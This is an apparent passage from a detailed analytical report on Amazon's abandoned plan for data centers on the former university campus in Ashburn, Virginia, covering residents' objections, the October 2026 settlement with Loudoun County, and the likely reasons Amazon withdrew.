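A better argument is that the land has more valuable uses. Briskman mentioned education, research and housing, and a site of more than 100 acres beside Route 7 could hold a lot of any of them. Data centers employ few people for the land they cover. Amazon replied that it supports an average of 10,200 full-time equivalent jobs a year in Loudoun. Hong puts the company's own workforce there at just over 3,400, so the larger figure presumably includes construction and suppliers. Neither number shows how many people would have worked in the four buildings.

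Rizer objected that the county had never "anticipated data centers" in the area and had tried for 20 years to keep them off Route 7. This is partly true. The Board did end by-right approval in the campus's type of zoning district in 2023, but it needed to only because the county's newer ordinance had until then allowed data centers in such districts, and the 2000 determination still stood. The county may never have wanted data centers on the campus, but for years its zoning rules gave companies no reason to think the site was off limits.

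Rizer also said that the land lacked the electrical infrastructure that data centers need. This was a serious problem but perhaps a temporary one, because he mentioned in the same interview that Dominion Energy, the main utility in the area, was planning a high-voltage line along Route 7. Amazon did not intend to build until the university left, which would have given Dominion several years to finish the line. Amazon would still have needed a connection to it and probably a substation. The lack of infrastructure therefore suggests that the project would have required more construction around the campus, but it is a weaker reason to think the project was impossible.

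The strongest of these complaints is that there was no public hearing. Amazon had promised "transparent public processes" in March, then chose a procedure that had none. It replied that it looked forward to working with "community stakeholders" during the review. Amazon could have held meetings voluntarily, but residents would have had no way to make it act on what they said.

Still, a hearing does not guarantee residents what they want. Murph describes a data center in Sterling called VA2, owned by Vantage. In 2022 Vantage applied to build about 354,500 square feet on 18 acres. A few months later it asked for a rezoning and a special exception to build about 803,000 square feet instead, and the county agreed. VA2's final size therefore depended on permissions that the Board could have refused, although Murph and the neighbors describe it as a by-right project. It is now one of the county's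 most disputed data centers. The neighbors say nobody told them at the start that it would have its own gas-fired power plant.

### Noise

The general objections to data centers would apply to almost any site in Northern Virginia. The evidence for them is good on noise, power lines and higher electricity bills, more mixed on air pollution and water, and weak on home values.

Most of a data center's noise comes from the fans and chillers that cool it, which run day and night on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators add to the noise during tests and power cuts. OPB's *Virginia is for … data centers?* (2025) includes residents' complaints about round-the-clock cooling noise, power, and water.

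The best-documented case in Virginia involves four Amazon data centers next to Great Oak, a subdivision of 291 homes south of Manassas, in Prince William County. Residents complained for 18 months of a low roar and a high screech. Amazon then reduced the sound by 10 decibels, according to a Prince William Times report quoted in Potomac Local News' *Amazon tones down its data center noise after residents sound the alarm* (2023). A 10-decibel reduction removes about 90 percent of the sound energy, which people hear as roughly half as loud. The screech remained, and Amazon was still working on it.

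Dale Browne, who then led the homeowners' association, said in Semafor's *NIMBYism hits US AI infrastructure buildout* that the noise came from 400 rooftop fans. Browne calculated that Amazon spent about $40 million replacing them, or roughly $137,000 for each home in Great Oak. Amazon would not confirm those details, but said its engineers had reduced the sound and that residents agreed. The case partly supports both sides, because the noise was real and Amazon could reduce it, but only after a long dispute and at a cost that a smaller company might have refused to pay.

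A data center's noise can also be within legal limits outside a house and still keep someone inside awake. Noise limits usually use A-weighted decibels, which discount low-pitched sound because the human ear is less sensitive to it. For a hum at 63 hertz, the discount is about 26 decibels. But low-pitched sound travels through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, and a steady hum can disturb sleep at a level that would be harmless during the day.

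The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which investigates state policy for Virginia's legislature, published *Data Centers in Virginia* in December 2024. The report predates the Amazon dispute but remains the broadest study of the industry's effects in the state. JLARC found that about a third of Virginia's data centers were near residential areas. It concluded that their noise was generally too quiet to damage hearing but could still affect the well-being of people who lived with it constantly. It recommended letting local governments require sound studies before approving a project and set limits specifically for low-frequency noise.

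Loudoun County has been slow to regulate data center noise. When the supervisors adopted design standards for data centers in 2014, they left out proposals for significant noise testing and large setbacks. In November 2026 county staff were working on new noise policies because the existing rules handled low-frequency sound poorly, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026).

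The noise reaching the campus's neighbors would have depended on the cooling equipment and its distance from their homes. Amazon planned to spread four two-story buildings over more than 100 acres, which left more room for buffers than most projects have. But under by-right approval, the supervisors could not have attached conditions such as quieter fans or a sound wall, as they can with a special exception.

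### Diesel generators and gas turbines

Most data centers keep rows of diesel generators in case the grid fails. Operators run them regularly to check that they work. The exhaust contains fine particles, which can damage the lungs and heart, and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

JLARC found that generators at Northern Virginia data centers emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed, based on emissions the data centers reported. The generators accounted for less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxide emissions and a far smaller share of its fine particle emissions. JLARC concluded that existing regulations largely limited the harm to air quality.

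Han and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion in *The Unpaid Toll*. They assumed that Virginia's data center generators emitted 10 percent of what their permits allowed, and used a federal Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where the pollution would travel and how many people it would make ill. They estimated health costs of $220 million to $300 million a year, including the cost of about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms.

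The two findings are compatible, because a source can be a small part of a region's pollution and still do measurable harm when millions of people breathe the air. Using JLARC's 7 percent instead of the assumed 10 lowers the estimate to roughly $155 million to $210 million. That estimate covers all the state's data centers, and the cost is spread over several states. Four more buildings would have added little to it, although people living next to the generators would have breathed more of the exhaust than the average person in the region.

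Gas turbines may be a bigger problem than diesel generators, because a data center that uses them for its main supply runs them all the time. VA2 in Sterling has eight turbines and no connection to the grid. Greg Pirio, who lives about 200 yards away, told Murph that the noise began in early 2025 and had been "disrupting our lives". Neighbors also reported fumes, black smoke, dry eyes and headaches. Dry eyes and headaches have many causes, and the residents' accounts alone are not enough to link them to the turbines. But the JLARC report's reassuring figures don't resolve these complaints, because they cover backup generators and predate the complaints.

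Vantage says it will use the turbines only until grid power becomes available, and that it has improved the sound panels and exhaust louvers. Amazon had not proposed turbines for Ashburn, but it might have considered them if Dominion had been unable to supply the campus in time. That possibility makes Rizer's point about the missing infrastructure more important. Briskman said the county's current review of its standards would cover power generation at data centers.

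### Power lines

Large data centers need more electricity than local distribution lines can carry, so the utility builds high-voltage transmission lines and substations to supply them. Turner told Murph that Dominion was building seven new lines in Loudoun to power data centers. Few people dispute that data centers are the reason for the new lines. They disagree mostly about the routes and whether to put the lines underground.

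Vicky Hu lives in Loudoun Valley Estates, an Ashburn neighborhood about a mile from an Amazon data center under construction. She came away from a 2024 open house understanding that the new power lines would run underground. According to the neighborhood's lawyer, Dominion Energy removed every underground route from its plans about a month before applying to the State Corporation Commission. One of the remaining routes would put a 185-foot pole in Hu's backyard.

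The commission approved that route on 29 June 2026 as a backup and ruled that underground lines were not feasible. Dominion's preferred route ran closer to two schools, and the school board had refused to give the company the land rights it needed. The school board and the homeowners asked the commission to reconsider, but it declined, which left the Virginia Supreme Court as the next step. Dominion says the region needs the line for reliable service.

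Amy Weinhouse, a lawyer at the conservation group Piedmont Environmental Council, argues that the commission reviews each line separately and never considers their cumulative effect. Her criticism seems sound, because once a county has approved a group of data centers, each line to serve them will look necessary when the commission considers it alone.

The objection to new power lines and substations applies only partly to Amazon's campus plan. Dominion was already planning its Route 7 power line before Amazon filed anything, so the line may still be built now that Amazon has withdrawn. The withdrawal probably does spare the neighbors a substation and the shorter lines to it.

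### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills in two main ways. First, utilities build power stations and lines to serve them, and regulators may divide some of that cost among all customers. Second, growing demand can raise the price utilities pay for electricity they buy from others. Dominion belongs to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and power markets across 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions to pay generators for being available in future years, and the auction price rises for everyone when expected demand grows faster than supply.

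The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics modeled Virginia's grid for JLARC with different amounts of data center growth. JLARC found that data centers were paying their full cost of service in 2024, so other customers were not subsidizing them. But it expected growth to raise everyone's costs. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, for generation and transmission. This forecast depends largely on how many data centers companies build and how regulators divide the costs.

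The market has since moved in the direction the auditors expected. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centers had added about $9.3 billion across the PJM region to the cost of the capacity auction for the year beginning June 2025. Dominion's customers are partly protected because the company owns many power stations, so the increase does not pass directly into their bills.

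In November 2025, the State Corporation Commission created a separate rate class for Dominion customers that need 25 megawatts or more, to address the problem of cost sharing. From 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60 percent of the generation capacity, even if they use less. This protects households if a data center closes early or never uses all the capacity it reserved, but demand can still raise market prices.

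The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says its members are committed to paying their full cost of service. Data centers in Virginia were doing so when JLARC examined the industry, so the claim that households were subsidizing them was wrong in 2024. The claim that data centers will make power more expensive has much better support.

The effect on electric bills is a poor argument against this site in particular, however. On a rough assumption of 150 to 250 watts per square foot, the four buildings would have drawn 120 to 200 megawatts, less than 1 percent of peak demand in Dominion's part of the PJM grid. If Amazon builds the same capacity elsewhere in the region, the effect on bills will be about the same.

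### Water

Many data centers cool the air by evaporating water, which uses much less electricity than mechanical chilling. They use the most water on hot days, when rivers are often low and other people also need more. Briskman raised a related concern about the campus, which is close to the Potomac River, a source of the region's drinking water.

JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that data centers in Northern Virginia together used at least 1.85 billion gallons in 2023, up from 1.13 billion in 2019.

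According to AWS's *Virginia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026), Amazon withdrew about 263 million gallons of water in the state in 2025. That would supply about 2,400 homes at 300 gallons a day, a common estimate for an American household. Its Northern Virginia data centers used 0.06 liters of water per kilowatt-hour that year, half the 2024 rate. The withdrawal and usage figures are Amazon's own, and they exclude the water that power stations use to generate its electricity.

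In Loudoun, 19 of Amazon's 22 operating sites use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater not fit to drink. This is a good answer to the worry that data centers compete with homes for drinking water, but a weaker one to concern about the river, because water that evaporates from a cooling system does not return to the Potomac as treated wastewater would.

Amazon also plans to "replenish" more than 630 million gallons a year in Virginia, well over twice what it withdrew. About 500 million come from a program that helps dairy farms reduce nutrient runoff. Cleaner runoff helps the Potomac and the Chesapeake Bay, but it does not add water to the river during a drought. The other two projects, which fix leaks in affordable housing and restore local watersheds, account for about 133 million gallons, or half of Amazon's withdrawals.

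The harm from water use depends heavily on location. In King George County, southeast of Loudoun, Amazon applied to renew a permit to pump up to 6.4 million gallons a year from the Potomac aquifer. This was a small amount, meant for employees and landscaping, not cooling. But a state report had just warned that groundwater was running short east of Interstate 95, an area that includes King George. Amazon changed its plans after State Senator Richard Stuart urged regulators to refuse the permit, according to All Virginia News' *Amazon changes course on water use* (2026).

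Ashburn is well to the west of that area and already has reclaimed water for data centers. Water was one of the weaker reasons to oppose the plan, unless Amazon could not have gotten reclaimed water to the campus.

### Home values

Buyers will probably offer less for a house if they can hear a data center or see a transmission tower from it, and they may also worry about what a company will build next. The organizers of the Ashburn Village petition refer to "numerous studies" showing that data centers can hurt property values, but do not name any.

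The available sales evidence does not show a general fall in home prices near data centers. Researchers at George Mason University's Center for Regional Analysis compared the prices of homes sold in Northern Virginia in 2023 with their distance from the nearest data center, accounting for differences between the homes. They found no sign that being close to a data center had lowered prices.

That result has limits. Data centers in Northern Virginia tend to be near jobs, highways and airports, which make homes more valuable, and a statistical model may not completely separate those advantages from the effect of the data center. An average over thousands of sales can also hide losses on a few streets, since a house within earshot of 400 fans may lose value even if one a mile away behind a line of trees does not. A stronger study would follow prices in the same neighborhoods before and after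 a company announced a data center, opened it and, as at Great Oak, made it quieter.

Transmission lines are a clearer risk to individual owners. If Dominion takes an easement across a yard, it must compensate the owner for the land rights and the fall in the property's value. Neighbors who only see the towers usually get nothing. A few households close to the data centers or the lines might have lost money even if average prices in Ashburn had kept rising.

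## What Amazon and the county agreed in October 2026

Amazon and Phyllis Randall settled the dispute in private talks. Randall announced the result, which she called Project Potomac Promise, at a press conference on 20 October 2026. Joshua Weissman, the Amazon Web Services vice president for data center delivery, appeared with her. If both sides do what they promised, the campus will have homes and public buildings instead of data centers. But the Board of Supervisors must still vote on the planned zoning ban on data centers, and Randall expected it to take about a year to reach that vote.

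### The terms

Hong and Potomac Local News report five commitments by Amazon and one by the county:

- Amazon withdraws its site plan for the four data centers.
- Amazon gives up any legal action to build data centers on the campus.
- Amazon gives the county about 25 acres along Route 7, with a stated value of about $65 million, for a community arts center and an indoor sports and recreation facility.
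- Amazon pays $5 million into the Loudoun County Affordable Housing Trust Fund.
- Amazon works with the county to rezone the rest of the land for mixed use, with more housing than anything else.
- The county fast-tracks the rezoning application.

Withdrawing the site plan is the simplest of these. Staff stop reviewing the plan, but the zoning stays the same. After the announcement, the campus was still under the 1972 ordinance, and it was unsettled whether a data center counted as an "office" under it.

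The promise not to sue covers the arguments Amazon could have made about the 1972 ordinance, vested rights and the 60-day rule. Amazon may have had a weaker case to give up in October than in August, because the 30-day deadline for appealing Teresa Miller's opinion had probably passed. But it might still have been able to sue, because the 30 days do not start until the county has given notice of the right to appeal, and Miller had written the opinion for Buddy Rizer, not for Amazon.

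At the price Amazon paid for the campus, the $5 million would buy less than an acre and a half of it. Weissman also told Hong that Loudoun would be "a focus" of Built Together, an Amazon program that includes community college tuition assistance and money for local projects. Amazon had announced the program a few weeks earlier, and Weissman did not say how much Loudoun would get, so the program is hard to count as part of the deal.

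Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports that Amazon will "repurpose" most of the campus for mixed-use and residential development. The other accounts describe only a commitment to rezone, which would allow homes on the land but not require anyone to build them. Amazon could sell the land to a homebuilder, lease it or leave it empty.

Potomac Local News reports that the new zoning would allow both market-rate and "attainable" housing, a word local governments generally use for homes that middle-income households can afford. The published terms do not specify the number of homes, the maximum height or the share that must be attainable. During the rezoning, Amazon and the county will have to settle these details, which will largely determine how much the land is worth.

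### What the donated land is worth

The stated value of the donated land is $2.6 million an acre, about a quarter less than the average of $3.5 million an acre that Amazon paid for the campus. At that average, Amazon paid about $88 million for the 25 acres. If the campus is only 111 acres, as JoJack reported, Amazon paid about $96 million for the 25 acres.

The $65 million is described as the land's fair market value, meaning the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on. Hong does not name an appraiser or say what uses of the land the estimate assumes. A buyer who can build data centers will usually pay more than one who can build only a sports hall. If the estimate assumes that data centers can't be built there, the gap of roughly $900,000 an acre is a crude measure of what Amazon paid for the chance to build them.

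Other explanations are possible. The purchase price also covered the university's buildings, which may not be on the donated part. Land along a busy highway may be worth more or less than land farther back. Amazon may also have paid more than anyone else would have.

The county's tax assessment is much lower, at about $880,000 an acre, which would make 25 acres worth about $22 million. The assessment is probably below the market price, but the stated value is about three times the assessment, and it would be useful to know how Amazon or the county arrived at it.

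Amazon keeps about 97 acres. It would have to sell them for about $4.4 million an acre to recover the full purchase price of the campus. At the donated land's value of $2.6 million an acre, they would sell for about $252 million, which is $175 million less than Amazon paid. The donated land accounts for $65 million of that difference.

The resale value of the campus as housing land is unknown, so this calculation is only an illustration. Homebuilders base what they can pay for land on the number and type of homes they can build on it. At $4.4 million an acre, the land for each home would cost $220,000 at 20 homes an acre and $110,000 at 40. Amazon therefore has a reason to ask for dense housing, which the residents who fought the data centers may also oppose.

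Other costs would lower the price. Builders would have to pay for streets and utilities, and attainable homes bring in less than market-rate ones. Amazon may also owe a lump sum for the lost Route 28 road taxes.

### How much of the agreement is binding

Hong, Williams and Potomac Local News all describe a deal or an agreement, but none mentions a signed contract, a Board vote or a deed restriction. One or more of these may exist, since the county attorney took part in the talks and lawyers normally put such terms in writing. But all that is confirmed about the commitments is that Randall announced them and Weissman publicly endorsed them.

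The difference matters most for the land. In Virginia, a promise to transfer land is generally enforceable only if the person making it has signed a written document. Even then, the county does not own the land until Amazon signs a deed and the county accepts it.

The county is also limited in what it can agree to. Randall is one of nine supervisors and cannot commit the others. A contract that binds the county would need the Board's authority, and Virginia's open-meetings law requires the supervisors to vote on it in public, even if they discuss the terms in private. They also cannot sell or sign away their vote on a rezoning. Because they must hold a public hearing before deciding on Amazon's application, the county can promise to process it quickly but not to approve it.

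If the Board refuses the rezoning, or approves far fewer homes than Amazon wants, Amazon might argue that its other commitments no longer apply. The county would presumably answer that Amazon gave up data centers unconditionally. Randall's account supports the county's position, since she presented the withdrawal and the promise not to sue as already agreed. A written contract would normally settle such a dispute.

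Each commitment becomes hard to reverse at a different moment:

| Commitment | What would make it hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| No new data center plan from Amazon | A signed promise not to file again |
| No legal action | A signed release of Amazon's claims |
| 25 acres for the county | A deed that the county has accepted and recorded |
| $5 million for housing | Payment |
| No data centers under any owner | A rezoning, a deed restriction or both |

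The order of these steps affects each side's bargaining power. If Amazon hands over the land and money before the Board votes, the county will have most of its benefits while Amazon still waits for permission to build homes. If Amazon waits until after the vote, the county could spend a year on the rezoning with only a promise of the land. Randall wants to start with the public buildings during the rezoning, so she probably expects the county to get the land early.

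### Whether someone could still propose data centers

If Amazon sold its 97 acres in the spring of 2027, before the Board had voted, the land would still be under the 1972 ordinance, and the buyer would not have promised Randall anything. The buyer could try to file a new site plan for data centers unless Amazon had put its commitments in a document that binds later owners.

The buyer would face two obstacles. Miller's opinion that the 2000 determination is obsolete removes the easiest argument for by-right approval. The Board also adopted a pause on data center and substation applications in Loudoun on 17 November 2026. The pause was to last 12 months when the supervisors advanced the proposal in September, according to Potomac Local News' *News Links* (2026). A 12-month pause from the date of adoption would end in November 2027, which could easily be before the rezoning is finished. An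 owner might also argue that the Route 28 law, which forbids stricter zoning rules in the district, prevents the county from applying the pause to the campus.

Amazon itself is less likely to try. It has publicly promised not to, and it would need the Board's votes for many of the other data centers it might want to build in Loudoun. These reasons to keep its word do not depend on the wording of a contract, but they would carry less weight with a buyer that had no other business in the county.

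A rezoning would provide much stronger protection. It would bring the land under the county's current ordinance, so neither Amazon nor a later owner could rely on the 2000 determination. Potomac Local News reports that the new zoning district would not allow data centers, even by special exception. To build one, a developer would have to persuade the Board to rezone the land again or change the district's rules, and either would require public hearings.

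The Board could also accept written conditions from Amazon, which Virginia law calls proffers. A landowner offers them voluntarily as part of a rezoning, often to make it more acceptable to the supervisors. They can limit how the land is used, set the number of homes, or include promises of land and money. Once the Board accepts proffers, they bind later owners until the Board changes them or rezones the land. They would be a natural way to make the October commitments enforceable.

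A future Board could still undo all of this with another vote. A deed restriction, which is a limit on land use that an owner records with the title and that binds later buyers, would be harder to remove. Amazon could record one that barred data centers on its 97 acres and let the county enforce it. A future Board could release the restriction, but a developer would need that release as well as new zoning.

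The county cannot rely on the university's sale terms for this, because they allowed a data center on the property, as Connect CRE's *Amazon Purchases GW’s Ashburn Campus for $427M* also reports.

### Substations and power lines

It is less clear that Amazon agreed to Randall's wider goal of keeping out supporting infrastructure, such as substations. She described that goal in the statement that Williams quotes, then said that Amazon had agreed to give up its application and any legal action to build data centers, without mentioning supporting infrastructure. The published lists of terms do not mention it either.

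A zoning ban on data centers would not automatically cover substations, because zoning ordinances usually treat them as a separate use. Banning substations entirely might be impractical, because they can also serve homes, and a new neighborhood on 97 acres would need a good deal of electricity. Amazon and the county could instead use the proffers or a deed restriction to limit the size of any substation, or to allow only equipment that serves buildings on the campus. The pause covers substation applications for now.

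Neither Amazon nor the county can make the final decision on high-voltage lines, because under Virginia law the State Corporation Commission's approval replaces local zoning approval. If Dominion Energy's planned Route 7 line crosses the donated land, Dominion will need land rights from the county. The county could refuse, as the school board did over another Ashburn line, but that might only move the route closer to homes.

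### From public meetings to a Board vote

Randall and Amazon chose mixed use, with housing as the main component, over research and development. Rizer had suggested both as replacements for the university. Residents had no formal say in that choice, and they will get hearings on the housing plan only after Amazon and the county have agreed on its general outline.

The process has four main stages:

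1. The county holds public meetings to ask residents what they want on the land, as Randall has promised.
2. Amazon files a rezoning application, with a plan of the site and any proffers.
3. County staff review the application, and the Planning Commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation.
4. The Board of Supervisors holds its own hearing and votes.

Hong reports that Randall expects the rezoning to take about a year, even on the fast track. Virginia law requires a decision on a rezoning application within 12 months, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer or withdraws. A year is fast only compared with other large projects, whose applicants often agree to extensions. The 12 months start with the application, so time spent on public meetings beforehand would not count toward the limit.

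A year from the announcement would be October 2027. If Amazon holds some public meetings first and files in early 2027, the vote could slip into early 2028, after the next county election in November 2027, when voters choose all nine supervisors. Randall and Amazon negotiated with the present Board in mind, and a new one could reject the plan or ask for changes, so both have good reason to finish before the end of 2027.

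After approval, Amazon or a builder would still need site plans and building permits, and Amazon would have to pay any lump sum it owed for the road taxes. Staff would handle most of this without another Board vote for homes that match the approved plan.

### The arts center and the sports facility

The county wants to start on the public buildings before the homes. "What we'll probably do is focus first on the indoor sports arena," Randall said, according to Hong. In the same answer, she said the county would also concentrate on the arts center while the rezoning went through. She did not clearly say which building had priority, and the county's plans did not seem settled.

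Accounts differ on whether the rezoning includes the 25 acres. Williams reports that Randall said the donated land would be zoned for mixed use, while Hong and Potomac Local News say the rezoning covers the land Amazon keeps. Both could be right if the county rezones the whole campus. The answer affects how soon the county can build. The county could start construction once it owns the land if the current zoning allows an arts center and a sports hall. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the rezoning vote, though it could design the buildings in the meantime.

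Virginia law also normally requires the Planning Commission to find that the location of a new public building fits the comprehensive plan before the county builds it. The commission would probably not object to an arts center on a former campus, but the review takes time.

The county also needs money for construction. The published terms include land for the two buildings and cash for housing, but no money to build them. Virginia counties often pay for such projects with bonds, and they usually need voters' approval to issue general obligation bonds, which are backed by county taxes. The first realistic chance for a referendum would be in November 2027. The county could start sooner if it used money it already had or found a private partner.

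### How the university's stay affects the timetable

Williams, citing the Hatchet, reports that the October agreement still allows the university to stay for up to five years. This almost certainly refers to the right to stay until early 2031 that the university got in the February sale, not a new five-year period. The university is unlikely to give up that right for little in return. On its transition page, it calls the arrangement "a critical component of the sale negotiation".

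The Board can rezone land while a tenant is using it, so the university's stay should not delay the rezoning. The stay could delay construction, since the nursing school and other large units plan to remain until at least summer 2028. Builders could start on the empty parts of the campus while classes continued elsewhere, but they would need to keep roads, parking and utilities working for the university.

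When the county can start constructing its public buildings depends largely on which 25 acres it gets. If the land is vacant, construction could begin years before the university leaves. If university buildings stand on it, the university would still have the right to stay after the county takes over, and the county would have to wait for the programs there to move or negotiate an earlier date.

If the Board approves the rezoning around the end of 2027, builders might spend another year or more on site plans and permits. The first homes on vacant land could then be under construction in 2029. Builders might not be able to start homes on the sites of the university's current buildings until 2031, the same year Amazon might have started building its data centers.

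## Why Amazon withdrew

Amazon gave only a general reason for dropping the plan, that people in Loudoun did not want it. But the company has kept trying to build some data centers elsewhere despite local opposition, so it probably had other reasons for giving up this site that it preferred not to discuss.

### What Amazon and Randall said

Joshua Weissman, a Loudoun resident and the Amazon Web Services vice president who appeared with Phyllis Randall on 20 October, said his team had approached Randall to work out a solution. Williams quotes him as saying, "We made the call to pivot away from it." Weissman denied that Amazon had ever judged the data centers to be "a bad idea" and said it had simply listened to the community.

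Randall spoke of meetings "over the past weeks" in which she aimed to rule out data centers. The two accounts are compatible if Amazon was already willing to drop the plan when the talks began. On 3 August the company was still looking forward to the county's review, so it changed its mind within the next eleven weeks.

Neither of them cited the zoning administrator's opinion, the electricity supply or the university's right to stay as a reason in their published remarks. This is only weak evidence that these didn't matter, because a company that has just resolved a dispute with a county has no reason to announce that its legal case was poor. Randall highlighted Amazon's promise not to sue, so the county seems to have taken the possibility of a lawsuit seriously.

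The dates help explain why Amazon withdrew more than the statements do. When Amazon filed the site plan in July, it already knew about the university's stay, the lack of power lines and its own other property in Loudoun. Between July and October, Teresa Miller called the 2000 determination obsolete, the supervisors moved closer to restricting other data centers, and more residents objected.

### The legal case

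Amazon announced its withdrawal less than three months after Miller's opinion and does not appear to have appealed. This roughly fits the explanation that Amazon withdrew because it expected to lose in court, since it would then have had reason to back down after the opinion and before spending much on lawyers.

Amazon has behaved differently in Warrenton, where it has kept fighting for the right to use its permit and approved site plan. Its position in Ashburn was much weaker, and may have been weaker still depending on which zoning ordinance the 2000 determination interpreted. Juli Briskman describes it as a ruling on Loudoun's 1972 ordinance, but a timeline of the county's data center policy published by the Central Pines Regional Council, a planning body in North Carolina, describes it as a reading of the 1993 ordinance. If the timeline is right, Amazon would first have had to show that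 the determination also applied to the older rules.

A recent case in neighboring Prince William County showed that even the supervisors' approval may not be enough to secure a data center project. Compass Datacenters and QTS had won zoning approval for adjoining campuses beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, but courts voided the approvals after a dispute over the newspaper advertisements that Virginia counties use to announce public hearings. *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Compass gave up its campus of more than 800 acres. QTS then dropped its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court, according to *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (Soisson, 2 July 2026). Amazon filed its Ashburn plan less than four weeks later, so the news evidently did not deter it.

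Amazon's weak case is a more convincing reason for its withdrawal than slow courts, because a lawsuit could have finished while the university was still on the campus. But the claim still had some value, since Randall wanted Amazon to give it up.

Miller's opinion and the date of the filing are on record, but there is no record of what Amazon's lawyers thought of the opinion. It is still fairly safe to infer that the opinion affected the company.

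### The wait for the university to leave

Amazon accepted the university's documented right to stay when it bought the land, so having to wait for the university to leave cannot explain why the company changed its mind in the fall.

Construction was perhaps five years away, so Amazon was unlikely to have hired builders or promised the space to customers. This helps explain why it lost little by withdrawing. It also had other places to build. About a week before the purchase, it had announced a $12 billion investment in data centers in Louisiana, according to CommercialSearch's *Amazon Pays $427M for Northern Virginia Campus*.

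Tying up $427 million in the land for five years would also cost about $118 million, at an assumed 5 percent a year. If the county rezones the campus by the end of 2027, Amazon could sell its part to homebuilders and recover some of its money years before a data center there would have opened. Amazon presumably thought in February that the data centers would be worth the wait, so the delay was not a sufficient reason to withdraw by itself. But the wait would have looked less attractive once the chance of approval had fallen, so the delay could have added to the effect of Miller's opinion.

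### Electricity

Buddy Rizer had said in March that the campus lacked the electrical infrastructure for data centers. Power was also short well beyond the campus. According to the Central Pines Regional Council timeline, the grid operator PJM told Dominion Energy in July 2022 that Dominion had underestimated how much power it would need. Dominion then limited the power it supplied to Loudoun's main cluster of data centers until it could finish new lines, which it expected to do in 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn* quotes a Dominion statement that describes part of the county's grid as "constrained for very high energy use customers".

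Amazon's data centers would have needed a lot of power. *Transmission Line Proposals to Serve Data Center Load Growth*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's description of a map of proposed lines, reports that data centers in Northern Virginia were requesting 60 to 90 megawatts per building. At that rate, Amazon's four buildings would have needed 240 to 360 megawatts. An estimate based on their floor space is lower, at 120 to 200 megawatts. The estimates may differ because companies often reserve more power than they expect to use at first, or because the Ashburn buildings were smaller than most.

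A lack of power seems unlikely to have decided the matter, because Amazon could have kept the site and waited. Dominion had announced its line along Route 7 in 2023, so Amazon could have known about the shortage and the planned remedy before it bought the campus. The limits on power were also due to end as much as four years before the university had to leave. There is no public sign that Dominion refused to supply the site. New lines are often late, and one along Route 7 could have met the same opposition as others in Ashburn, but Amazon would have had several years to see whether the line was delayed.

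The need for a substation is a better reason to think electricity mattered. Even if Amazon had won by-right approval for the data centers, it might have needed separate permission for the substation, and the four buildings would have been worth little without power. The supervisors were already preparing a temporary halt on data center applications, and the version they adopted in November also covers substations. This problem is plausible, but nothing published shows that Amazon had applied for a substation.

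### Amazon's other business in Loudoun

Amazon had much more at stake in Loudoun than one campus. A 2024 study found that it owned more than 20 parcels in the county, according to WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight*. It needs the supervisors' votes for most new data centers there, and it also depends on local agencies. For example, it began using treated wastewater for cooling in Loudoun in 2018, after working with the public utility Loudoun Water to change the utility's permit, according to AWS (2026).

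The supervisors were considering stronger measures while the Ashburn plan was pending. On 1 September they postponed a vote on a proposal to stop 23 data center projects by ending the grandfathering that let them continue under older rules (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). Given how much land Amazon owns, some of the 23 may have been its own, though that is a guess. Even if none were, the proposal showed that the Board was willing to consider stopping projects it had earlier decided to spare. A lawsuit over the campus would have set Amazon against supervisors whose votes it might need elsewhere.

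The size of Amazon's concessions fits this explanation. If Amazon had only wanted to escape a bad case, it could have withdrawn its site plan and kept all its land. Amazon also promised the county 25 acres and $5 million, and sent a vice president to stand beside Randall. But it wants a rezoning that would let it sell the rest of the land for housing, so it may have offered the land and money only to win that vote, and not because of its other sites.

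Amazon gets nothing on those sites under the published terms. The Board still adopted its pause on new applications four weeks after the announcement, so the deal failed if Amazon had hoped to prevent the pause. Amazon may have hoped only that supervisors would view its next application more favorably once the pause ended. The company's land holdings and the Board's proposals are documented, but their influence on Amazon's decision to withdraw is an inference.

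Weissman also linked the withdrawal to Built Together, an Amazon program that helps with community college tuition and funds local projects. The promises he described to Hong are about spending and do not commit Amazon to avoid places where residents object, so they would not have required it to leave the campus.

The timing does suggest a connection, though, because Amazon announced Built Together in roughly the same weeks that its team was meeting Randall. Offering a county money for colleges while suing it over a former university campus would have been awkward. But the program was probably another attempt to improve Amazon's local standing rather than a cause of the withdrawal.

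### Amazon's record elsewhere

Public opposition alone does not seem to be enough to make Amazon withdraw. In five recent disputes in Virginia and Maryland, the company did not consistently give up when it met strong opposition.

| Site | What Amazon had from local government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ashburn | A general ruling from 2000 that the county had since called obsolete | Withdrew, but kept most of the land |
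| Louisa County, third campus | A pending application | Withdrew, but continued with two other campuses |
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Support from county commissioners, three of whom then lost primary elections | Withdrew |
| Warrenton | A permit and an approved site plan | Continued, through an appeal and lawsuits |
| King George County | A deal that the supervisors approved and then moved to undo | Continued, but gave up a groundwater permit |

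Louisa County, a rural county northwest of Richmond, is the closest parallel to Ashburn. Amazon was already building two campuses there when it applied for a third. Residents objected to the likely noise, traffic and effect on their quality of life. *Amazon cancels data center in Louisa County* (Janney, 2025) reports that Amazon withdrew the application in July 2025 and attributes the decision to the backlash. The project was still at the application stage, so Amazon did not yet have the right to build.

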